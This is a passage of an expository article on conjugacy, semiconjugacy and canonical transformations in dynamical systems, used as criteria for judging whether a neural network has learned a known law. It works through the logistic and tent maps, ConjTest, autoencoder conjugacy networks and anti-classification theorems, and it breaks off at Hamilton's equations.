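# Conjugacy and canonical transformations as tests of whether a neural network has learned a known dynamical law

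## What makes two descriptions the same dynamical system

A dynamical system is a set of states together with a rule for how they change over time. Examples include the planets moving under Newton's law of gravity and a cup of tea cooling according to an equation. The same system can have very different equations depending on which quantities we use to describe it. Mathematicians have several definitions of when two sets of equations differ only in that choice. The central one is conjugacy, a translation between the states of two systems that matches the motion of one to the motion of the other. Mechanics also uses a stricter notion, the canonical transformation, which changes positions and momenta together and keeps Hamilton's equations in their standard form.

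Researchers have begun to apply these definitions to neural networks. Suppose a network trains on recordings of a pendulum and then predicts new swings well. Its internal state is a list of several hundred numbers, none of which is the pendulum's angle or angular velocity. The network may be running the pendulum's law in unfamiliar coordinates, or it may be doing something else that agrees with the pendulum on the swings tried so far. Good predictions on a limited set of swings don't distinguish these cases. Inspecting the internal numbers doesn't either, because even the correct law would look unfamiliar in such coordinates. The test should allow any change of coordinates and nothing more. Several such tests exist, and they differ in what they accept as a change of coordinates.

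### States, rules and coordinate maps

A system's state must contain enough information to determine its future. In a textbook on bifurcation theory, the mathematician Yuri Kuznetsov gives the example of a pendulum. Its state must include both angle and angular velocity, because a pendulum pointing straight down may be at rest or at the fastest point of its swing. For a neural network, the investigator has to decide which internal activity to treat as the state. In a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself at each step, the usual choice is the vector of hidden activations. If the chosen numbers don't determine their own next values, they are not a state, and the investigator has no dynamical system to compare with a physical law.

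The rule of a dynamical system can be a map or a flow. A map f takes the state x to the state f(x) one step later. A flow moves the state continuously and usually comes from a differential equation x' = f(x), where x' is the rate of change of x.

Now take one system with states x and map f, and another with states y and map g. A coordinate map h assigns to every x a state y = h(x). The systems move alike under h if

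h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every x.

The map h translates states of the x-system into states of the y-system. It is a conjugacy if it has an inverse and if taking a step in the x-system and then translating always gives the same result as translating first and then taking a step in the y-system. Applying this one-step condition repeatedly shows that the results also agree after any number of steps.

For flows the same has to hold at every time t. Write φₜ(x) for the place that x reaches after time t, and ψₜ(y) likewise for y. Then h(φₜ(x)) = ψₜ(h(x)), and differentiating at t = 0 with the chain rule gives

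Dh(x) f(x) = g(h(x)),

where Dh(x), the Jacobian matrix, is the table of partial derivatives of h. The left side is the velocity of the translated point, and the right side is the velocity that the y-law assigns to a point in that place. An experimenter can check this form state by state, without simulating either system.

A simple example is the pair of decay laws x' = -x and y' = -3y. Both variables decay to zero, y at three times the rate of x. The map h(x) = x³ turns the first law into the second, because if y = h(x), then y' = 3x² · (-x) = -3x³ = -3y. If x starts at 2 and y at 8, then when x has halved to 1, y has halved three times, also to 1, so y is still x³.

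So the cube is a conjugacy, and both it and its inverse, the cube root, are continuous. But the cube root isn't differentiable at 0, where its slope is infinite. Any other conjugacy h has the same problem. Starting from x = 1, the condition becomes h(e⁻ᵗ) = e⁻³ᵗ h(1), so h must be a multiple of the cube on the positive numbers, and the same argument covers the negative ones.

### The grades of sameness

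Whether the two decay laws are "the same" depends on what kind of map h may be.

A semiconjugacy satisfies the same equation as a conjugacy, but the coordinate map h need not have an inverse. It may send many states to one, provided that it is continuous and reaches every state of the target system. For example, in the system x' = -x, v' = -5v, the map that keeps x and discards v is a semiconjugacy onto the decay law x' = -x. If h did not have to reach every state, a map sending everything to 0 would satisfy the equation for any system, since 0 is a resting point of the decay law. *Testing topological conjugacy of time series* (Dłotko, Lipiński and Signerska-Rynkowska, 2023) includes this requirement in its definition of semiconjugacy.

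Orbital equivalence preserves all the states but not the timing. The map h must be continuous in both directions and carry trajectories onto trajectories with the same direction of motion, but the speed along them may change. For the decay laws, the map y = x meets these conditions. Kuznetsov calls this relation topological equivalence and reserves "orbitally equivalent" for systems that differ only in speed. The relation might suit a network whose internal steps don't correspond to a fixed number of seconds. In general, the ratio of speeds can vary from place to place. For linear flows, however, Berger and Wynne (2026) show in *On Lipschitz equivalence of finite-dimensional linear flows* that when the orbits of two flows match, a single uniform rescaling of time makes the flows conjugate, though their definition also lets time run backwards.

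Two systems are topologically conjugate if a continuous map with a continuous inverse carries the solutions of one to those of the other and preserves their timing. Topological conjugacy therefore implies both semiconjugacy and orbital equivalence, neither of which implies the other. The decay laws x' = -x and y' = -3y are topologically conjugate through the map y = x³. This is worrying if the aim is to identify a law, because the rate of decay is nearly the whole content of x' = -x.

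Topological conjugacy is even looser in two dimensions. McSwiggen and Meyer's *Conjugate Phase Portraits of Linear Systems* compares six planar systems in which every trajectory falls into the origin, in some along straight lines and in one along spirals, at various rates. All six are topologically conjugate. Kuznetsov constructs a conjugacy between a straight-line system and a spiral one. It turns each circle of radius ρ through an angle of -ln ρ, so the twist grows without limit towards the centre. By the same reasoning, a pendulum in air that swings a few hundred times before stopping and a pendulum in treacle that sinks without swinging count as the same system near rest under topological conjugacy.

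Smooth conjugacy requires h and its inverse to be differentiable, so the two systems must have the same rates at corresponding fixed points (states that the rule leaves where they are). Differentiating the flow equation at a fixed point gives A = M⁻¹BM, where A and B are the matrices that describe small motions around the two fixed points and M is the Jacobian of h at that point. A and B therefore have the same eigenvalues, the numbers that give the rates of decay, growth and rotation. The two decay laws have eigenvalues -1 and -3, so they are not smoothly conjugate. A system that approaches its fixed point in a straight line is also not smoothly conjugate to one that spirals in. Kuznetsov describes smoothly conjugate systems as practically identical, one system in two sets of coordinates.

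In *Differentiable Dynamical Systems* (1967), Smale considered smooth conjugacy too fine for classifying systems because it preserves eigenvalues, so even a tiny change to a rule can put it into a new class. This sensitivity is useful for testing a physical law, but no trained network will reach a decay rate of exactly 1. An exact test of smooth conjugacy therefore always fails, and in practice somebody has to choose a tolerance.

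Canonical equivalence is the strictest grade and requires a smooth conjugacy that is also a canonical transformation. It applies only to systems with positions and momenta, which excludes the decay laws. It preserves everything smooth conjugacy does, as well as the areas spanned by pairs of position and momentum.

Continuous maps that are not differentiable can differ in roughness, which matters when h comes from fitting. A map is Hölder continuous with exponent α if the distance between outputs is at most a constant times the distance between inputs raised to the power α. A smaller α allows a rougher map. McSwiggen and Meyer show that two straight-line sinks with rates 2 and 1 admit a conjugacy with exponent 1/2 but none with a larger exponent. For rates 3 and 1, the same argument gives 1/3, the exponent of the cube root. A larger ratio between the rates therefore makes even the smoothest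 available conjugacy rougher. A flexible fitted h can approximate the cube root with a very steep segment near zero and still have a small average error, so anyone using such a fit should carefully check its slope around fixed points.

### What an invariant can settle

If a proposed h fails, another might succeed, so failed candidates don't prove that two systems are different. Invariants can. An invariant is a quantity that a given grade of coordinate map cannot change, so if two systems differ in it, no map of that grade connects them.

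A periodic orbit is a trajectory that returns to its starting point, and its period is the time this takes. Multipliers are the factors by which small displacements grow or shrink, either in one step near a fixed point of a map or in one circuit near a periodic orbit. Topological entropy measures how fast the number of distinguishable trajectories grows with their length. Lyapunov exponents are the average exponential rates at which neighbouring trajectories separate or converge. For the decay laws, they are -1 and -3.

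| Invariant | Orbital equivalence | Topological conjugacy | Smooth conjugacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fixed points and periodic orbits, and whether each is stable | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Periods | may change | keeps | keeps |
| Topological entropy (bounded, closed state space) | may change | keeps | keeps |
| Eigenvalues at fixed points of flows; multipliers at fixed points of maps | may change | may change | keeps |
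| Lyapunov exponents (bounded, closed state space) | may change | may change | keeps |

A semiconjugacy need not fully preserve any of these invariants. It can merge two fixed points into one or collapse a periodic orbit to a point, and the target system's entropy can be lower than the original's but not higher. Further invariants come from the Koopman operator, which maps a measurement of the state to the same measurement taken one step later.

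Topological conjugacy preserves periods because h respects timing. If x returns to itself after time T, so does h(x). Two frictionless oscillators with different frequencies are therefore not even topologically conjugate, although they are orbitally equivalent. This difference matters when testing whether a network has learned a particular pendulum, but not when the question is only whether a system oscillates. Moriel, Ricci and Nitzan (2023) studied the second question in *Let's Do the Time-Warp-Attend*, in settings from chemical reactions to gene circuits. To detect oscillation regardless of frequency or amplitude, they trained a classifier on many warped copies of one simple oscillator and kept only the direction of each velocity vector.

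Agreement in an invariant proves much less than disagreement. It establishes equivalence only if the invariant is complete, meaning that any two systems of the kind in question that share it are equivalent. Complete invariants exist mostly for narrow classes:

- Rotations of a circle: Dłotko and colleagues cite the fact that two of them are topologically conjugate exactly when their angles agree up to sign.
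- Flows near a fixed point with no eigenvalue on the imaginary axis: the numbers of eigenvalues with negative and with positive real part decide local orbital equivalence, as Kuznetsov explains.
- Linear flows: Berger and Wynne give the condition for smooth conjugacy, which is that the two matrices be similar, that is, the same up to a linear change of coordinates.

Even for linear flows, the eigenvalues may not be enough to identify the system. McSwiggen and Meyer compare u' = -2u, v' = -2v with u' = -2u, v' = u - 2v. Both systems have -2 as a repeated eigenvalue. In the uncoupled system, trajectories run straight into the origin from all directions, while in the coupled one they all arrive tangent to a single axis, and no smooth change of coordinates removes that tangency. We should not expect a few matching numbers to be enough to identify a chaotic system either. If a network reproduces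 the fixed points, entropy and leading Lyapunov exponent of a known law, it has passed several tests it could have failed. That is some evidence that it learned the law, but it may still be a different system.

Finite data also limit what a test of conjugacy can show. Dłotko and colleagues point out that an infinitesimal change in a parameter can destroy conjugacy if it crosses a bifurcation, even though short recordings from just before and just after look almost identical. Their tests can provide evidence against a proposed h but cannot prove that it is right.

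### Recovering the state from one measurement

Experimenters seldom record a full state. A camera may give the pendulum's angle and not its velocity, and many networks train on a single series of such readings. In 1981 Floris Takens proved that this is often enough. Let the physical system have states y and rule g, and suppose it has settled onto an attractor, the set of states towards which it tends, of dimension m. Take any measurement s and list d successive values of it:

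(s(y), s(g(y)), ..., s(gᵈ⁻¹(y))).

If d is at least 2m + 1, then for typical systems and typical measurements, each list corresponds to exactly one state on the attractor, and the correspondence is continuous in both directions. Such a list is called a delay embedding. Advancing the list one step drops the oldest value and adds the next, and this operation is topologically conjugate to g on the attractor.

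A frictionless pendulum swinging to a fixed height traces a closed curve in the plane of angle and velocity. A curve has dimension 1, so the bound is three successive angles, but two angles measured close together are enough because their difference gives the velocity. Dłotko and colleagues note that the bound is often larger than necessary, and that in practice the attractor's dimension is almost always unknown. Analysts therefore add readings to the list until adding more no longer separates points that had looked like neighbours.

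The theorem explains how a network that never receives a velocity can still hold the full state. It also means that a network that only stores its last few inputs has an internal state that corresponds exactly to the physical one. In that case the pendulum supplies the dynamics, because the stored list changes only when a new reading arrives. To find out whether the network itself contains the law, the investigator has to cut off the readings and let the network run on its own predictions.

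Suppose the network runs that way and its outputs match the real measurements exactly and forever. Then its outputs necessarily define a coordinate map h from network states to physical states. Let x be the network's state and f its rule. The d successive outputs starting from x form the delay list of some physical state y, so we define h(x) = y. One step later, the network's outputs form the delay list of g(y), which gives h(f(x)) = g(h(x)). If the network's runs together cover the attractor, h is a semiconjugacy from the network states in use onto the physical system.

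Actual networks predict imperfectly, for a limited time, and on a limited range of motions. But the argument suggests that when a network already predicts well on some states, finding an h that roughly works on those states adds little information. We learn more by checking whether h is smooth and reasonably simple, and whether it also works on states that weren't used to fit it.

### When the network has extra dimensions

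A pendulum's state has two dimensions, while a network's may have several hundred. No continuous map between spaces of different dimension has a continuous inverse, so the full state spaces cannot be conjugate, whatever their dynamics. The comparison therefore has to use something smaller than the network's full state space.

One option is to restrict the comparison to an invariant subset, a set of network states that the rule never leaves. Trajectories often settle onto a thin surface or curve, which can have the same dimension as the known system. Bramburger, Brunton and Kutz (2021), in *Deep Learning of Conjugate Mappings*, use the same effect in physical models. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs them, to serve as h and its inverse on the attractor alone, while fitting a simple rule for the compressed variables. In one case, they studied the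 Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, an infinite-dimensional model of turbulence-like chaos. They recorded its state only when the trajectory crossed a chosen surface, and a quadratic map accurately described the sequence of crossings.

The other option is a semiconjugacy from the whole network space, or a large part of it, onto the physical one. This is a stronger claim. Suppose, for example, that a network follows u' = -u + v² and v' = 5v. The line v = 0 is invariant, and on it the network obeys the decay law x' = -x exactly, so a test that samples only that line finds a smooth conjugacy. But a v of 0.001 grows past 20 within two units of time and makes u grow too, so the map that keeps u and discards v is not a semiconjugacy. A test on an invariant subset therefore needs a second test just off it, especially when the network runs on its own slightly wrong predictions.

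When the extra directions are harmless, a smooth semiconjugacy can still be tested by comparing eigenvalues. If a semiconjugacy h from the network to the physical law is differentiable and its Jacobian at a fixed point is surjective, every eigenvalue of the law there must also be an eigenvalue of the network. For example, a network with u' = -u and v' = -5v has eigenvalues -1 and -5, while the law has only -1, because -5 belongs to the discarded variable v. If an eigenvalue of the law is missing from the network, no such h exists. A match is weaker evidence in a larger network, unless the investigator has worked out beforehand which directions carry the prediction, because one or two of several hundred eigenvalues may well lie close to the physical values by accident.

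## The logistic and tent maps: an exact change of coordinates and its detection from data

The tent map and the logistic map are simple chaotic systems with an exact, known conjugacy between them, which makes them good for trying out any test of conjugacy. Both act on the numbers from 0 to 1. The tent map T sends x to 2x if x is at most 1/2 and to 2(1 - x) otherwise, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at a peak of height 1. The graph of the logistic map, L(y) = 4y(1 - y), is a parabola of the same height.

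### A conjugacy that is not smooth

The coordinate map is h(x) = sin²(πx/2). It rises continuously from 0 to 1, and its inverse, (2/π) arcsin √y, is continuous too. To check that it is a conjugacy, first translate and then take a step. Since 2 sin θ cos θ = sin 2θ,

L(h(x)) = 4 sin²(πx/2) cos²(πx/2) = sin²(πx).

The other order applies T first and then h. If x is at most 1/2, then h(T(x)) = h(2x) = sin²(πx). If x is larger, then h(T(x)) = sin²(π - πx), which is again sin²(πx). The two orders agree for every x. For example, h turns the tent orbit 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, ... into 0.095, 0.345, 0.905, 0.345, ..., which is the orbit of L from 0.095.

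The change of coordinates h is the only conjugacy between these two maps. Any conjugacy must send 0 to 0 and the position of the tent's peak to the position of the parabola's peak. It must also match, in order from left to right, the points that reach the peak's position after one step, after two steps and so on. These points come arbitrarily close to every number in the interval, so they determine h.

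Because the logistic and tent maps are topologically conjugate, they have the same topological invariants. After n steps, the graph of either map has 2ⁿ rising or falling pieces, each of which spans the full height of the interval and crosses the diagonal once. Both maps therefore have 2ⁿ points that return to themselves after n steps, and both have topological entropy log 2.

The tent map has fixed points at 0 and 2/3, with multipliers (slopes) 2 and -2. The logistic map has fixed points at 0 and 3/4, with multipliers 4 and -2. The different multipliers at 0 rule out a smooth conjugacy. They differ because h is approximately a multiple of x² near 0, so doubling x quadruples h(x). The slope of h is zero at both ends of the interval, so its inverse has infinite slope there.

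Everywhere else, h and its inverse are smooth. The chain rule gives L'(h(x)) h'(x) = h'(T(x)) T'(x), and when we multiply this equation over all the points of a periodic orbit, the factors of h' cancel. Every periodic orbit except the fixed point at 0 therefore has the same multiplier in both maps. If a network had learned the tent map, its multipliers would differ from those of the logistic map only at that fixed point.

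Comparing histograms would make the opposite error. A typical tent orbit spends 10% of its time below 0.1 and a typical logistic orbit about 20%, because h maps roughly the first fifth of the interval onto that tenth. The change of coordinates preserves the share of time spent in a region only if h is applied to the region too.

### Just below 4

The conjugacy depends on the factor 4. With a smaller factor l, the parabola f(x) = lx(1 - x) peaks at l/4, so it does not reach every value between 0 and 1. Any map of this interval that is conjugate to the tent map must reach them all.

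At l = 3.99, the conjugacy fails even if we discard the part of the interval that the map can't reach. Trajectories settle between about 0.00995 and 0.9975, which excludes the fixed point at 0 and leaves only one fixed point, while the tent map has two. At lower values of l, roughly between 3.83 and 3.86, the long-run behaviour is a cycle of three points.

Joseph Skufca and Erik Bollt developed a way to grade such failures, which Dłotko and colleagues review. They keep the equation h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) but no longer require h to be continuous or invertible. A solution is called a commuter. With the tent map as g, one can find it by starting from any guess for h and repeatedly replacing it:

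- for x up to 1/2, the new h(x) is h(f(x))/2;
- for x above 1/2, the new h(x) is 1 - h(f(x))/2.

Each round at least halves the largest difference between any two guesses, so all guesses converge to the same function, the commuter. At l = 4 the commuter is (2/π) arcsin √x, the exact conjugacy. At l = 3.99 it jumps from about 0.484 to 0.516 at x = 1/2. It also has a jump half as large at each point that reaches 1/2 in one step, a quarter as large at each point that takes two steps, and so on. In the range with the three-point cycle, the commuter also sends whole intervals to single values, so it has no inverse.

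The homeomorphic defect measures how far the commuter is from being a homeomorphism, a continuous and invertible map with a continuous inverse. The result depends on how one weights the failures. At l = 3.99 the commuter's largest jump is only 0.03, but its values omit nearly every tent orbit that ever rises above 0.968, as almost all tent orbits eventually do. The values therefore form a set of total length zero, and by that measure the map at l = 3.99 is very far from the map at l = 4.

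Dłotko and colleagues also note that Skufca and Bollt's method is rigorously justified only under restrictive assumptions, such as the contraction that makes the guesses above converge, and that it runs into serious problems in higher dimensions. They add that later versions divide the state space into labelled cells and compare sequences of labels, but that finding a suitable division is often infeasible even when the equations are known.

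### A test that needs only recordings

The commuter method needs the formulas for both maps. For a trained network or a laboratory system, there may be only recordings. ConjTest, which Dłotko and colleagues introduced, takes a recorded trajectory A = (a₁, ..., aₙ) of a map f, a recorded trajectory B of a map g, and a proposed coordinate map h. It checks at each point of A how nearly the two orders of stepping and translating agree:

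ConjTest = (1 / (n · diam B)) · Σᵢ d_H( h(fᵗ(Uᵢ)), gᵗ(h̃(Uᵢ)) ).

Here Uᵢ is the set of the k points of A closest to aᵢ, including aᵢ itself. The first route follows these points t steps along their own recording and then applies h. The second route applies h first. Since g is known only at the recorded points, h̃ replaces each translated point with the nearest point of B, and the route then follows B for t steps.

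The Hausdorff distance d_H between the two resulting sets is the largest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other. ConjTest averages d_H over all i and divides by diam B, the greatest distance between two points of B, so a value of 0.1 means that the average Hausdorff distance is a tenth of the diameter of B.

The convergence theorem applies when f and g are continuous, the state space of g is closed and bounded, and the trajectory B comes arbitrarily close to every state in that space as it gets longer. Under these conditions, if h is a semiconjugacy, ConjTest tends to 0 as B grows, for any fixed k and t. The rate doesn't depend on the length of A or on where A starts. The proof uses the fact that a long enough B has a point very close to each h(aᵢ), and the two are still close after t steps because g is continuous.

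A value that stays large as B grows is therefore evidence against h. The theorem has no converse, so a small value doesn't prove that h is right. Suppose both recordings come from the logistic map and h sends every state to the map's fixed point at 0. The first route always ends at 0. The second starts from the recorded point nearest to 0, typically less than a millionth away in a recording of 2,000 steps, and is still very close to 0 after five steps. This h would almost always score below 0.01, even though it is useless.

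Running the test in both directions excludes it, since the reverse comparison needs an inverse of h. For a true conjugacy, both values tend to 0 when both recordings fill their state spaces. But two low values can't prove a conjugacy, because they come from finitely many points. ConjTest also isn't a statistical test, since it has no threshold or known rate of false alarms.

### Rotations of a circle

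The first experiments used rotations of a circle of circumference 1, where the right answers are known. The reference was a rotation by α = √2/10 (about 0.141 of a turn), recorded for 2,000 steps from the point 0. The nonlinear copy in the table is the same rotation in the coordinate √x, so h(x) = x² maps the copy to the reference.

Dłotko and colleagues compared ConjTest with two measures that do not need h but assume that the i-th points of the two recordings correspond. FNN finds each point's nearest neighbour in one recording and counts how often the corresponding pair in the other is more than r times as far apart. KNN measures how much a neighbourhood in the second recording must grow to contain the counterparts of a point's k nearest neighbours in the first. All these measures depend on which recording comes first. The table gives one direction, with r = 2, k = 5 and t = 5.

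| Recording compared with the reference | h in ConjTest | FNN | KNN | ConjTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rotation, different starting point | identity | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.001 |
| Angle α + 0.02 | identity | 1.0 | 0.257 | 0.201 |
| Angle 2α | identity | 0.393 | 0.003 | 0.586 |
| Nonlinear copy | square | 0.063 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nonlinear copy with noise up to 0.05 | square | 0.987 | 0.150 | 0.142 |

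For the wrong angles, the ConjTest value is the offset after t steps divided by 0.5, the greatest possible distance on this circle. With t = 5, an error of 0.02 per step grows to 0.1, which gives a value of 0.2. For the doubled angle, the offset is 5α = 0.707, or 0.293 the short way round, which gives 0.586. With t = 7, the offset would be 0.990, almost a full turn, and the same wrong candidate would score about 0.02, so testing one value of t is not enough.

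The rotations by α and 2α are semiconjugate but not conjugate. The semiconjugacy is the two-to-one map that doubles every position on the circle, since 2(x + α) = 2x + 2α. Both recordings start at 0, so matching them by index pairs each x with 2x, and the low KNN value correctly reflects this relation. Dłotko and colleagues treat that value as a false positive because they take the rotations to be neither conjugate nor semiconjugate. The doubling map also stretches small distances by exactly 2, which was the FNN threshold, so rounding errors probably decided which points FNN counted. The ConjTest value of 0.586 rejects the identity as a coordinate map but does not test the doubling map.

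When Dłotko and colleagues varied the angle in small steps, FNN jumped from 0 to 1 at the slightest change, while ConjTest rose in proportion to the change. They found a similar contrast with noise. A graded response is more useful for testing a trained network, though it again requires choosing a tolerance.

### Chaotic recordings

Dłotko and colleagues also ran the tests on the logistic map, again with 2,000 points. ConjTest gave 0.0 when they compared a logistic orbit with the tent orbit from the corresponding starting point, using the exact conjugacy as h. A second logistic orbit with a different starting point scored 0.017 with the identity as h, and an orbit with l = 3.99 scored 0.099. The 0.017 is a useful baseline because both orbits follow the same law and differ only in starting point.

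FNN and KNN couldn't make this distinction. KNN gave 0.825 for the different starting point and 0.831 for the different parameter, and FNN was close to 1 for both. In a chaotic system, the nth points of two orbits with different starting points soon stop corresponding, so any measure that relies on this correspondence will reject a perfect copy of the law.

They also used ConjTest in both directions to group logistic recordings for values of l from 3.4 to 4.0. Recordings with the same l but different starting points always fell into the same group. However, h was the identity throughout, so the method grouped recordings whose values were similar and changed in similar ways. It would have put two conjugate systems in different groups if their coordinates were very different.

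The search for the conjugacy h covered only increasing functions on a coarse grid, which still left about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ candidates. The program started from the poor guess x⁵, changed one grid cell at a time, and kept a short record of recent changes to escape dead ends. It used 500 points of a logistic orbit and 500 of a tent orbit with an unrelated starting point. The best candidate, found at step 612 of 1,000, lay close to the arcsine formula. So the data can reveal the conjugacy without a formula, at least in one dimension and when the search allows only invertible candidates.

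The Lorenz system is a harder case. It consists of three differential equations for x, y and z, whose solutions circle irregularly around two wings. Dłotko and colleagues recorded 10,000 points and compared them with delay embeddings, the lists of successive readings that can stand in for a full state. Here h sends each Lorenz state to the list of readings that begins at that moment. With readings from a different trajectory and t = 10, ConjTest gave:

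- 0.236 for single readings of x, 0.016 for pairs and 0.010 for triples;
- 0.391 for single readings of z and 0.017 for triples;
- 0.010 for the full states of the other trajectory.

Triples of x did as well as the full states. Triples of z did only slightly worse, although they can't be conjugate to the original. Reversing the signs of x and y turns one solution of the equations into another with the same z, so readings of z can't distinguish the two wings. The good result for z isn't quite a failure of the test, because if the lists of z are long enough to determine their own next reading, the map from Lorenz states to these lists is a semiconjugacy, and by the theorem the value should go to zero in this direction. Losing the distinction between the wings is a problem only in the reverse direction, where one list would have to map to two different states.

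In the same experiment, ConjTest was exactly 0.0 in every case when the readings came from the same trajectory as the states, even for single readings of z. The coordinate map had matched states to readings by time, so the two routes through the formula were identical by construction. If someone recorded a network's activations alongside the physical states it was tracking and defined h by matching times, the value would likewise be zero whatever the network computed. To avoid this, one has to fit h on some trajectories and test it on others.

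A variant called ConjTest⁺ is less prone to error. It enlarges the second set to include every point of B that lies as close to h(aᵢ) as the translated neighbours do. It gave scores of at least 0.33 for single readings of x from the same trajectory. In a chaotic system, its scores still rise with t because neighbouring points spread over the attractor, so two scores are comparable only at the same t.

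### Networks that learn the coordinate map

A neural network can search a far larger range of coordinate maps than a grid allows. Bramburger and colleagues use autoencoders to predict the next state as h⁻¹(g(h(x))). The encoder computes h, the decoder computes its inverse, and the simple partner map g is learned along with them. They chose this design because fitting a simple formula directly to chaotic data often failed. They applied it to the Rössler and Lorenz systems, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and the Mackey–Glass equation, in which the rate of change depends on an earlier state. For the last two, a quadratic g accurately described the crossings of a chosen surface.

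Because the partner map g is simple, the result can also be checked against the original equations. A conjugacy matches periodic orbits one to one, so Bramburger and colleagues compute periodic points of g, send them back through the decoder, and use them as starting guesses in a search for periodic solutions of the original equations. This search can fail, so finding an orbit where g predicts one is evidence beyond a low training error. It supports only an approximate match, because the search can succeed from an inexact guess.

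Carney, González-Tokman and colleagues (2025), in *An Improved Autoencoder Conjugacy Network to Learn Chaotic Maps*, found that learning g can make training unstable. They tested a network of the earlier design, with g(y) = c₁y + c₂y², from five pairs of starting coefficients, and training broke down completely for two of them. Their own design fixes g as the logistic map with factor 4, so only the encoder and decoder have to be learned. It computes g through the tent map, using the exact formulas for h and its inverse given above.

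They trained it on single steps from many starting values spread evenly over the interval, because long computed orbits of chaotic maps are unreliable. The tent map is an extreme case because, in ordinary binary arithmetic, each step discards one binary digit of the starting value, so the orbit reaches exactly 0 after about 55 steps.

The test maps included some that are conjugate to the logistic map with factor 4 and some that are not. One conjugate example is x → 16x(1 - 2√x + x), which equals [4√x(1 - √x)]², so √x follows the logistic map exactly. The doubling map, which sends x to the fractional part of 2x, is not conjugate to the logistic map because it has a jump, which no continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse can remove. The same is true of the Pomeau–Manneville map, whose orbits alternate between calm stretches and chaotic bursts. The table gives prediction errors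 in millionths and includes, for comparison, an ordinary feedforward network and a physics-informed network that was given the map's equation during training.

| Target map | Conjugate to 4y(1 - y)? | Conjugacy autoencoder | Ordinary network | Physics-informed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, factor 4 | yes | 1.5 | 21 | 10 |
| Logistic, factor 3.90 | no | 1.5 | 564 | 11 |
| Logistic, factor 3.57 | no | 1.0 | 69 | 1,614 |
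| 16x(1 - 2√x + x) | yes | 4.5 | 44 | 81 |
| Katsura–Fukuda, parameter 0.5 | yes | 1.4 | 381 | 84 |
| Doubling | no | 91 | 5,415 | 7.1 |
| Pomeau–Manneville | no | 7.4 | 14 | 1.2 |

Carney and colleagues conclude that their design tends to make larger errors when no conjugacy exists. The error for the doubling map, about 60 times that for the logistic map, supports this. But the logistic maps with factors 3.90 and 3.57 are not conjugate to the map inside the network either, and their errors are as low as any in the table.

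This can happen, for example, if the encoder leaves x unchanged and the decoder multiplies by 0.975. The network then computes 0.975 · 4x(1 - x) = 3.9x(1 - x), which is a perfect prediction for factor 3.90, although the decoder is not the inverse of the encoder. Training penalises the difference between x and its reconstruction, but the published table covers only prediction. To count a low prediction error as evidence of conjugacy, we would also need to know how accurately the decoder undoes the encoder.

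### Why no list of numbers settles the matter in general

Foreman and Gorodetski (2022) proved in *Anti-classification Results for Smooth Dynamical Systems. Preliminary Report* that, in dimension two or more, no Borel function assigns numbers to each diffeomorphism (a smooth invertible map with a smooth inverse) so that two diffeomorphisms are conjugate exactly when their numbers match. Smale had hoped for such a classification in the 1960s. With one, we could test for conjugacy by comparing numbers computed separately for each system, without the hard work of finding h.

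A Borel function is, roughly, one that can be computed from approximate information about its input in countably many steps, including limits. This definition is broad enough to cover the number of periodic points of every period and the rate at which that number grows. Combining infinitely many such quantities into one invariant doesn't help, because the theorem also covers infinite lists. The theorem also holds for smooth conjugacy.

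The proof encodes infinite sequences of 0s and 1s as maps of the plane. It chooses two points, a and b, and places around each a sequence of discs that shrink towards it. Each map slowly rotates the inner part of every disc and leaves everything outside the discs fixed. The nth disc near a and the nth disc near b have different rotation periods, and the nth digit of the sequence determines which disc gets which period. Further discs with their own periods distinguish a from b, so no conjugacy can exchange the two points.

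The maps are conjugate exactly when the two sequences agree from some digit onwards. If the sequences differ in finitely many digits, a continuous h can swap the corresponding discs. If they differ in infinitely many, h would have to carry discs arbitrarily close to a over to b while fixing a, which no continuous map can do.

A complete invariant must give the same number to all sequences that eventually agree and different numbers to all others. Suppose we choose a sequence's digits by tossing a coin. Changing finitely many tosses doesn't change the invariant, so by Kolmogorov's zero-one law each digit of the invariant takes a single value with probability 1. Almost all sequences would then get the same number, even though two randomly chosen sequences almost never agree from some point onwards.

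A similar problem arises in systems less unusual than maps with infinitely many tiny rotating discs. Goncharuk (2025), in *Anti-classification for flows on two-tori*, proved a similar result for orbital equivalence of flows on a torus, the surface of a ring. It holds even for flows given by analytic formulas, which rule out constructions with such discs. She also showed that hard-to-classify flows occur in generic families of smooth flows with seven parameters, so producing one doesn't take infinitely many coincidences.

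*Anti-classification Results for Conjugacy of Diffeomorphisms on Manifolds* (Peng, 2025) shows that in dimension two or more, one can't classify diffeomorphisms up to topological conjugacy even by attaching a countable structure to each, such as an infinite network of points and links, and comparing the structures. In dimension one this is possible.

Peng's other, much simpler example is the rotations of a torus by two angles chosen so that every orbit is dense. Two such rotations are conjugate exactly when an integer matrix with an integer inverse maps one pair of angles to the other, up to full turns. For example, the rotation by (α, β) is conjugate to the one by (α + β, β). No Borel function gives a complete numerical invariant for these rotations. But if we know the angles of two rotations exactly, we can compare them by going through the countable list of such matrices. So the absence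 of a complete invariant does not by itself rule out comparing two given systems.

Even that comparison can be impossible for diffeomorphisms in general. Foreman and Gorodetski showed that the set of conjugate pairs is not Borel in dimension five or more, and Peng reports that others have since extended this result to all dimensions.

Some restricted classes of maps can still be classified up to conjugacy because their members vary less. Two rotations of a circle, for example, are conjugate exactly when their angles agree up to sign. A diffeomorphism is structurally stable if any sufficiently small smooth change to it gives a map that is topologically conjugate to the original. Foreman and Gorodetski point out that structurally stable diffeomorphisms fall into only countably many conjugacy classes, which can therefore be numbered.

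The theorems also concern all systems at once, whereas a test of a trained network usually involves one known law. By a standard theorem on group actions, the maps topologically conjugate to a fixed diffeomorphism of a closed, bounded space form a Borel set, so the theorems do not rule out a complete test for a single law. If the law is structurally stable, a network that approximates it and its derivatives closely enough will pass an exact test of topological conjugacy. The logistic map with factor 4 lacks this guarantee, as the change to 3.99 showed.

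## The pendulum and the canonical transformations of mechanics

Complete invariants are rare for chaotic maps, but a frictionless pendulum has one as long as it swings without going over the top. This invariant is a single curve, which determines whether another mechanical system is equivalent to the pendulum under canonical transformations, the strictest kind of equivalence. The curve also shows how a system can be smoothly conjugate to the pendulum and still follow a different law.

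### Hamilton's equations and the symplectic condition

Hamilton's equations describe a system through its positions q, its momenta p and one function H(q, p), the Hamiltonian, which here is always the energy:

q' = ∂H/∂p, p' = -∂H/∂q.

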